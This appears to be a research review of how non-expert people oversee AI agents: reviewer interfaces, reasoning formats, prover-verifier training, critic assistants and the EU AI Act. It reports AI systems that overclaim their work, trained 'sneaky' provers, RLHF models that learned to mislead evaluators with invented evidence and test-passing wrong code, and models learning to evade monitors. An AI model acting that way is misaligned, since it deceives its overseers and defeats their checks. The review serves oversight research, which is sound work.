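The tests of auditing tools provide little evidence about non-specialists. AI agents did the work in *AuditBench* and in the tests of natural language autoencoders, and the auditors in the sandbagging game also wrote the paper about it. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that lets people search for features by familiar topics, such as food or animals. It illustrates the display with the researchers' own explorations and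 reports no user tests. The people who compared passages for Tian and colleagues may have needed no AI training, but they only judged whether texts were similar, not what a feature meant for the model's behaviour.

Plain-language readings would be the easiest of these tools for a payments engineer or a doctor to pick up. They are also the easiest to misuse, because readers may not realize they need help interpreting them, as they would with an attribution graph. A doctor can catch an invented patient name by checking the medical record, but has no record for checking a claim that the model doubted its diagnosis. Anthropic's researchers try to confirm such findings with independent methods before fully trusting them, but those methods include attribution graphs and activation experiments, which require specialist training.

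## Which interfaces help reviewers find errors?

Most reviewers work with an answer, some written reasoning and an action log, which a designer has arranged on the screen. The designer can turn the log into a diagram, link each claim to its source, or list the conditions an answer has to meet. In experiments, new layouts have often made reviewing feel easier. There is much less evidence that they help people catch more errors, and the best of it comes from school arithmetic problems.

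### Checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its interface shows a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

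In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The tasks were adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket, saving a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

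The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent added two items to the basket, but the log recorded three. The participant read the log and believed it.

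Some participants saw a problem and let it pass. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Accepting an incomplete result is reasonable for a dinner plan but would be dangerous for a payments release. Nine of the 12 participants also complained that the text, plans and screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts.

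### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

The second study tested three shorter displays. Its 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They could still open the full log.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The citation display was a short written account of the answer, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
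- The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
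| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The ranking in the first row is uncertain because the percentages represent only 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each display was also tested on its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often justified it by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. These participants were judging the plan, and an agent can carry out a good plan badly. For the aquarium, a good plan is to look up the ticket prices, work out the cost of four visits and subtract the price of the passes. But a box labelled "look up ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

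A reasonable process is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers often come from one too. If half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, seeing a reasonable process lowers the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to about 46%. Seeing an unreasonable process raises it to 80%. For example, one participant correctly rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child.

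Visible evidence could also reassure people too much. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. If the reviewer and the designer both overlook a criterion, its absence won't be obvious from the display.

The specification may have helped because it showed what the agent had failed to find, which one participant said the other two displays couldn't do. Participants also went back to the full log eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, partly because the specification's list was confusing without an account of what the agent had done. If the specification did improve accuracy, this extra reading may be part of the reason.

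### Faster, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the original display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and each requirement and assumption linked to highlighted passages in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

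The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 seconds with the original. The spread was about 61.7 seconds, and the correction for this sample is about 0.97, so

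g ≈ 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no saving. Across all answers, the new display saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display (g = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that both came from a drop in false alarms, where participants rejected right answers. Participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display (a hit rate of 54%), so the new display didn't help them find more errors, though it may have helped them find errors sooner.

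People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display. Their average confidence that they had judged correctly rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 (g = 0.85). This estimate is uncertain too, with an interval for g from 0.01 to 1.88. If the effect is real, reviewers who miss an error with the new display might be more likely to approve the work without asking a colleague to look again.

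The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the labels by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the log wrongly listed it as met. In the payments case, a tick beside "read all 221 files" would make the agent's overclaim more convincing. The tick would be much more useful if the software based it on the files that the agent's tools had opened.

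Participants also tended to check what they could easily verify, such as a sum or whether a screenshot matched the text, and overlooked errors elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. They might not make that effort at work. All 12 had used agents before and still missed nearly half of the wrong answers, so familiarity with agents gave them only limited protection, though the study had no novices for comparison.

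### The same problem in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats of written reasoning. They kept 27 problems that it had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in each of 42 traces. They recruited 50 participants in university classes. Each participant looked for errors in all six formats of one problem, and only some of these traces contained an error.

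| Format | Noticed the error | Located it, if they chose a step | False alarms on sound traces | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
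| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

People noticed nearly all the errors in every format, but they located them more accurately in some formats than in others. With step-by-step text, 95% of those who chose a step chose the right one, compared with 57% for plans, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A plan may make an error harder to locate because the reader can blame either the plan or the step that carries it out.

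The evidence against splitting a problem into smaller ones is much weaker. People located errors in that format almost as well as in step-by-step text. They raised more false alarms (five in 24, compared with two in 26), but that difference could easily be chance. The problems also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions only for the smaller-problem and template formats.

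Participants' preferences didn't fully match their performance. Plans received 13 votes for the most helpful format and step-by-step text received 11, which is little evidence of a general preference for plans. The mismatch was clearer for critical evaluation. Participants most often chose smaller problems for this, and only six chose step-by-step text, although participants did at least as well with it.

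Headings and plans also did little to help people identify which steps mattered. Lim and colleagues asked people which step was most important for reaching the answer, and measured agreement with a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. Agreement ranged from 0.11 for templates to 0.37 for the format with several solutions. People using templates were the most likely to notice a change of approach but agreed least about the key step, so a heading can show where a new part begins without showing whether the answer depends on it.

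### Reasoning that readers can click through

Interactive displays let readers move through a solution at their own pace. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested three such displays with 125 undergraduates. Each student saw one format and checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, naming the faulty step if they thought there was one.

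The first interactive format, iCoT, keeps the text but shows one step at a time. The second, iPoT, turns the solution into lines of simplified code and tracks the value of each variable. The third, iGraph, puts the quantities in the problem in boxes and uses arrows to show which quantities are used to calculate others. All three also show the problem beside the solution, with a summary and matching colours for each quantity.

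| | Plain text | iCoT | iPoT | iGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Errors located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. The share of errors that students located is better evidence, and it was significantly higher with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences in time were not significant.

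A 19-point gain from a diagram is large, but the result needs to be replicated. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. The interactive formats also added several features at once, so the gain may come from the colours or the problem summary as much as from the interactivity.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found no such gain from a related design. The model wrote self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result labelled. Readers could click a step to see which earlier ones it relied on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on it, and the model would redo the solution from that point.

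Eighty people recruited online each judged four solutions to school arithmetic problems, two of them wrong. One group used the new format and the other used plain step-by-step text. On scales from 1 to 7, the new format was rated significantly more useful (5.83 against 5.43) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But the group using it judged fewer solutions correctly (62% against 68%), and their feedback led to a correct solution less often (36% of cases against 60%), though neither difference was significant.

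The second comparison includes only people who had recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 people with the new format and 24 of the 43 with plain text. That gap might also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the participants' impression that the new format was more useful.

Both experiments used problems from GSM8K, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why one found a benefit and the other didn't. The amount of text is a more likely reason. Zhou and colleagues aimed to keep the reasoning the same and change how students saw it, while Schröppel had the model write more self-contained steps, which made its output about three times as long. The extra text may have offset the benefit of the labels. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people did worse with a full trace, although the groups they compared saw work by different models.

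The tasks also differed. Zhou and colleagues' students nearly always had an error to find, which researchers had planted in a particular step. Schröppel's participants first had to decide whether there was an error, and the errors were the model's own. A model that misreads a problem at the start may write a consistent solution to the wrong problem, in which no single step looks out of place.

The results for diagrams also conflict. The graph had the best results in the arithmetic study, but the flowchart had the worst in the second study of the web agent. The contents of the boxes may partly explain this difference. A student can recalculate the number in a graph's box from the numbers that lead to it. A box in the flowchart contains a claim that the agent visited a website and found something there, which the reader can't confirm without opening the page or a screenshot of it.

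### What gets a reviewer to check?

This contrast between the diagrams fits Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's 2024 argument that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify that the AI's answer is right. Suppose an AI system identifies which exit a maze leads to. If it draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. Even a perfectly faithful picture of which parts of the maze most influenced the system wouldn't show whether the answer is right.

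On this account, designers should focus more on showing reviewers the decisive evidence than on describing how the system reached its answer. But for some claims, there is no such evidence. In the final study of the web agent, every participant thought that it hadn't searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. A link can prove that a website gives a certain price, but not that the agent found the best source. Similarly, no explanation can verify today whether a business proposal will succeed.

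Even when people can verify an answer, they may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough. In a simple version of this idea, let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, h the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss that the reviewer would avoid, and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

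p × h × L > C

Suppose that 2% of records are bad, a check catches 70% of them, and each one missed costs £1,000. Checking a record then saves £14 on average. If the reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, a 20-minute check costs £20, which is more than it saves, but cutting the check to 10 minutes would make it worthwhile. This could explain why the participant who had doubts about the aquarium's website accepted the answer anyway, since a wrong answer in an experiment has almost no consequences.

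The third study of the web agent shows a limit of this account. A display may reduce C without raising h, in which case reviewers finish sooner but still overlook the same proportion of errors. Glancing at a row of ticks is about the easiest check possible, but reviewers will catch very few errors that way if the ticks come from the agent's own report. Designers who want to make checking easier therefore need to measure how many errors reviewers catch, as well as how long they take.

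A third account puts more weight on habit, since people may accept advice quickly without considering whether to check it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt this quick acceptance. An interface might require people to make their own decision before they see the AI's, make them wait for its advice, or give the advice only on request. The features reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

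Reviewers who commit to their own figure for the aquarium passes first have to explain why the agent's is different. Without their own figure, they can only judge whether the agent's account sounds reasonable, and people who judged it that way in the second study were misled. The experiments with apartment prices are consistent with this, since seeing the model's formula did no harm when people had estimated the price beforehand.

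But reaching an independent answer may take as long as doing the whole job. If an agent has reviewed 221 files, a company is unlikely to have an engineer review them all again before reading its recommendation. Before reading it, the engineer could instead write a list of what a safe release requires and what evidence would show that the agent had checked each point. Comparing that list with what the agent checked could expose a requirement the agent never considered. Nobody has tested this approach on agents' work, and the engineer's list may have gaps.

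Delaying the explanation may not be enough if the reviewer has nothing to decide while waiting. *Seeing the Reasoning*, an experiment on checking factual claims, compared several ways of presenting a model's reasoning, including after a delay and on demand. How the reasoning was presented had no significant effect. People's trust and willingness to take the AI's advice depended more on whether the reasoning was correct and how certain it sounded. Another way to interrupt quick acceptance is to present the case against the AI's answer beside the case for it. In one recent experiment, this was the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

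The three accounts are compatible, and a reviewer may need everything they recommend, but they make different predictions. If habit is the main problem, making people commit to a judgement first should help even when checking is already quick. If effort is the main problem, people should check more when the stakes are higher, even if the interface stays the same. If neither change helps, the evidence on the screen may be too weak to settle the matter. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to independently vary the order of judgement, the effort of checking and the strength of the evidence, with the same reviewers and the same errors.

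### Giving reviewers a procedure

An organisation can also change how people use an existing interface. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* describes a study in which people used new tools to look for flaws in an AI system's decisions. Participants found some flaws on their own, and markedly more when the researchers told them to use the tools in a more structured and rigorous way.

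Researchers have adapted the after-action review, which the US Army uses to learn from exercises, to reviewing AI. Reviewers go through what should have happened, what did happen and why. Writing down what should have happened makes them commit to an expectation before they consider what did happen, and following the same order for every case makes it harder to check only the easy parts.

The university's article doesn't give the size of the increase, so we can't tell from it whether a procedure helps more than a better display would. Some of the extra flaws may also not be real. A fair test would include sound decisions as well as faulty ones and record how long the procedure takes, since a reviewer with hundreds of cases may soon start filling in the form without examining them.

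## Can AI assistants make a model's reasoning clear to less expert overseers?

Even with a better display or procedure, the reviewer still has to read the model's reasoning. To reduce the expertise needed, some researchers train models to write checkable solutions. Others build AI assistants that search and criticise a model's work, which could spare the reviewer some of the reading. A third proposal, still mostly an idea, is for the model to teach its overseer in conversation.

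### Training a model to be checkable

A model trained only to get the right answer can become harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on school arithmetic, before reasoning models were common. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training.

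The researchers' remedy was a game between two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier studies a mixture of right and wrong solutions, including ones from provers in earlier rounds, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover practises two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

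Both models then return to their starting state before the next round. Only the solutions carry over, so the next verifier's training data includes those that fooled the last one. The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from rewarding text that merely sounds right.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch:

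R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it doesn't fit the role

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 5, 3 and 1. The average is 3, so the first solution earns 2 if it is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. The other two lose 1 each, even if they are correct. The prover therefore has to write correct solutions that a weaker reader can recognise as correct.

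Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before this training, and far more of them were correct. The game therefore seems to have preserved the model's original clarity, which ordinary training reduces. Contractors also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

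Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that the smallest verifiers couldn't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though poorly chosen settings may also explain the failures.

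### The price of clarity

Making solutions checkable lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 percentage points, from 80% of answers right to 60%. A company would be reluctant to give up that much accuracy for clearer working.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid trading accuracy for clarity by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer or makes a wrong solution convincing. A "sneaky" translator receives the right answer and has to argue for a different one.

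On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model that Kim and Lee trained to be both correct and checkable was right 22.3% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of translation, because the single model had no separate space to work through a problem before writing its solution. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

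Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is much weaker than requiring it to match the process that produced the answer, because the translator could reach the same answer by an argument the solver never used. For an arithmetic problem this hardly matters, since a valid argument shows that the answer is right. For the payments release, the reviewer could read a tidy argument that the code is safe and still not know whether the agent had read the files. A translated solution also shares a weakness with any trace summary, because another model selected what to leave out.

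Both versions of the game need training problems with known answers, such as school arithmetic, so neither can train a model on questions like whether to fund a clinic. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clarity learned on checkable problems will carry over to other problems, but they didn't test this.

### A weaker model as the reader

If small models could stand in for less expert people, developers could measure clarity cheaply. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses small, weak models to measure the clarity of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. The researchers cut each trace off partway and had a weak model finish the problem from there. The two main weak models had about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

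The score, called first-order transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. For example, if the weak model gets 20% of problems right after seeing a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% after the whole trace, the score over those four points is 55%. A trace that states the answer in its first line could get a high score, so a second score measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread along the trace. The researchers also removed every cut-off point after the answer had appeared, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed much the same.

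More accurate models were not generally clearer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, solving 81% of problems, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer. Across the models, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of −0.39, a loose tendency with large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third on accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third for transfer. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is therefore too strong.

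Traces from models with higher transfer scores were sometimes easier to check. The researchers had weak models judge whether complete traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, when the judges called a trace wrong, they were much more likely to be correct if it came from a model with a high transfer score. On the law school questions, the judges raised fewer false alarms about such traces but didn't catch more errors. In graduate-level science, transfer scores didn't predict how well the judges did after controlling for trace length. The researchers suggest that a reader can redo a calculation from the trace but can't work out a missing scientific fact. Human novices probably have the same difficulty, because a clearly written trace can still leave out facts they don't know.

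A weak model is still a poor substitute for a novice, and the study included no human readers. Longer traces tended to score higher for transfer (a correlation of 0.68), while people who saw full traces in the LSAT experiment solved fewer problems. Unlike a human reader, a small model doesn't get bored partway through a long trace. It may also know more chemistry than a novice and less about how a hospital ward runs. Finishing someone else's solution is also a different task from noticing an error in it.

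Models can also use text that people find hard to follow, as Bhambri and colleagues' training experiment showed. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their game that rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but contractors judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. The human results are weak evidence because they come from a pilot with design flaws, but they are a reason to test any such method on people before relying on it.

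### Assistants that search and criticise

An assistant can help even if the model's own writing is still hard to understand. One collection of agent transcripts can contain 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 20,000 hours to finish it, or ten years of full-time work.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, reads such collections for the overseer. The overseer starts with a broad worry, such as whether an agent is cheating on its tests, and Docent offers examples and follow-up questions until the worry becomes a precise question with evidence for the answer. Other assistants investigate a model directly, by searching for prompts that make it misbehave or describing what parts of its network respond to. These assistants needn't be as powerful as the systems they examine. Transluce trained a model with 8 billion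 parameters to describe neurons, and it outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at this task.

This approach relies on problems being easier to check than to find. Finding the one transcript in which an agent faked a result may take an enormous search, but a person can read that transcript in a few minutes. This advantage disappears when the assistant finds nothing, because the only way to confirm that result is to search again. For the payments release, an overseer can easily check the claim "the agent never opened these two files" but not "I found no problems with the review."

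Critics are assistants that look for faults in a single piece of work. Most tests of critics with people predate reasoning models. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. It also flagged bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it flagged fewer of these than it did alone.

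In a debate, a second critic argues the opposing side. Kirchner and colleagues cite mixed evidence from studies in which people judged answers to questions about a story. In a 2022 study, debates between human writers didn't help readers who had little time. In a 2023 study, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In a 2024 study, models trained purely to persuade helped non-expert judges, apparently because each model faced an opponent and much of the argument consisted of quotations verified against the story. In the recent experiment on explanation formats, seeing the case for and against an AI's answer also helped people.

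These results suggest that criticism helps when it points a person to evidence. A critic that gives only a verdict leaves a less expert overseer with one more claim to accept or reject. In the payments case, someone who can't read code can do little with "batch authorisation looks weak", but "line 40 checks the first account and nothing checks the second" at least gives them something specific to ask an engineer about or to test with two accounts.

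### A model that teaches its overseer

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should help explain itself. They define agentic interpretability as a multi-turn conversation in which the model infers what the user knows and offers help unprompted, to help the user understand the model better. They compare the model to a good teacher, who judges a lesson by what the student has understood.

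Overseers with different expertise could ask an AI assistant to explain different things. A payments engineer could skip the explanation of authorisation and ask how subagents work, while an AI engineer could do the reverse. Researchers at Google DeepMind imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. They also imagine specialists altering a model's internal activity while it explains what has changed, so that the specialists can compare its explanation with the changes they made.

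All of this is hypothetical, because the paper is a position statement with no experiment. It draws on earlier work in which grandmasters learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. But grandmasters are among the most expert players, and they can test a chess idea by playing it. An overseer often has no equivalent way to test a model's explanation of itself.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour and depends on a cooperative model, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly in high-stakes cases that might involve deception. They also note that models have little insight into why they do well or badly.

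Evaluation is also difficult because the person's questions become part of the method. Two reviewers who ask different questions receive different explanations, and neither conversation can be repeated exactly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that a model explaining its own limitations may introduce new errors. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a final report, like the minutes of a meeting, that other people could inspect. They also propose a test of simulatability.

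The risk depends on what the overseer asks. A reviewer who asks the payments agent what an entry point is can check the explanation in a textbook. But if the reviewer asks why the agent recommended release, the answer may be tailored to what this reviewer finds plausible. Explanations fitted to the gaps in an overseer's knowledge can teach or persuade, and the overseer may not notice the difference during the conversation.

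### When approval is the reward

All three approaches could produce text that only seems clear. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the usual version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

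The researchers compared two models before and after such training. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test with their own inputs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

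| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models barely became more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

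The retrained models' mistakes were harder to spot. In the reading task, their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and the invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, but tended to pass the simple tests that people write. One wrong program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

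Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators with more and less expertise. The students were misled despite their Python experience, but a professional given an afternoon for the task might have done much better.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on part of this result. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score whether an argument sounded good.

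Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and room for written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher reward no longer went with lower accuracy. They attribute the original effect to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and higher reward still didn't go with lower accuracy, so the change of model or the written reasoning must also have made some difference.

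The researchers did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers are. This matters because a model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time and reviewers accept 47% of its wrong answers. For every 100 questions, they accept about 24 wrong answers. If the model improves to 72% and reviewers accept 70% of its wrong answers, they accept about 20. The total falls slightly, even though reviewers now catch only 30% of the model's errors, down from 53%.

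The programming result has held up better, although the software also cut about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They point out that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that real evaluators can't check a long document for every answer. The second point has some force for oversight, because people often judge an agent's report without seeing its sources. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about rewards from judges who can't see the facts, but poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback misleads people by default. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding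 approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

### Checking the helper

One response to the objection is to reward models for output that overseers can check, instead of output they approve of. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for correct answers, and these models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The prover-verifier game also trains the verifier on deliberate attempts to fool it. Both methods need known answers during training, so they are least useful for the tasks where overseers need the most help.

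Another answer is to use an assistant that is independent of the model. If two assistants each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Using a different brand of model doesn't guarantee independence, since the jury of three models unanimously accepted a false security report. The assistant should also work from different evidence where possible, because the monitor in the AISI test did worse when it read the model's reasoning too.

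Organisations also need to test assistants on failures that arose by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that monitors a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had been almost perfect at recognising a model trained to write sabotaged code, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs in their own study. If developers train a model to satisfy an assistant, the model may learn to evade it, which is a reason to keep some assistants for audits only.

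Finally, the overseer can check samples of the assistant's work. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may fail, because the checker can be misled too. Rereading a persuasive argument is an especially weak check. A better one is to compare a claim with something the model didn't write, such as the software's log, a database or the result of a new test.

The sample should include records the assistant cleared, because checking only flagged records can't show what it missed. If an overseer checks 50 cleared records at random and finds no faults, up to about 6% of the cleared records could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level. If the overseer checks 300 and finds no faults, the limit falls to about 1%.

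A less expert overseer can do much of this without reading code or attribution graphs, but still has to know which records the software produces and which the model writes. For the payments release, the overseer might ask the assistant for the log entry that shows the agent opening a particular file, find that entry in the original log, and check the subagents' logs if it isn't there. The overseer also has to recognise when a log isn't enough to answer the question. An entry can prove that the agent opened the file on batch payments, but someone who understands payments has to judge whether the agent should have noticed that only the first account was authorised.

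## How much must an overseer understand to do the job?

The best-known legal duties on human oversight are in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that overseers can understand its relevant capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), override the output and stop the system.

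Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in the 2025 seminar report by Langer and colleagues. Oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but neither article specifies how much an overseer must understand or how to test it.

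These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply anyway. A company that buys a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Act requiring an overseer.

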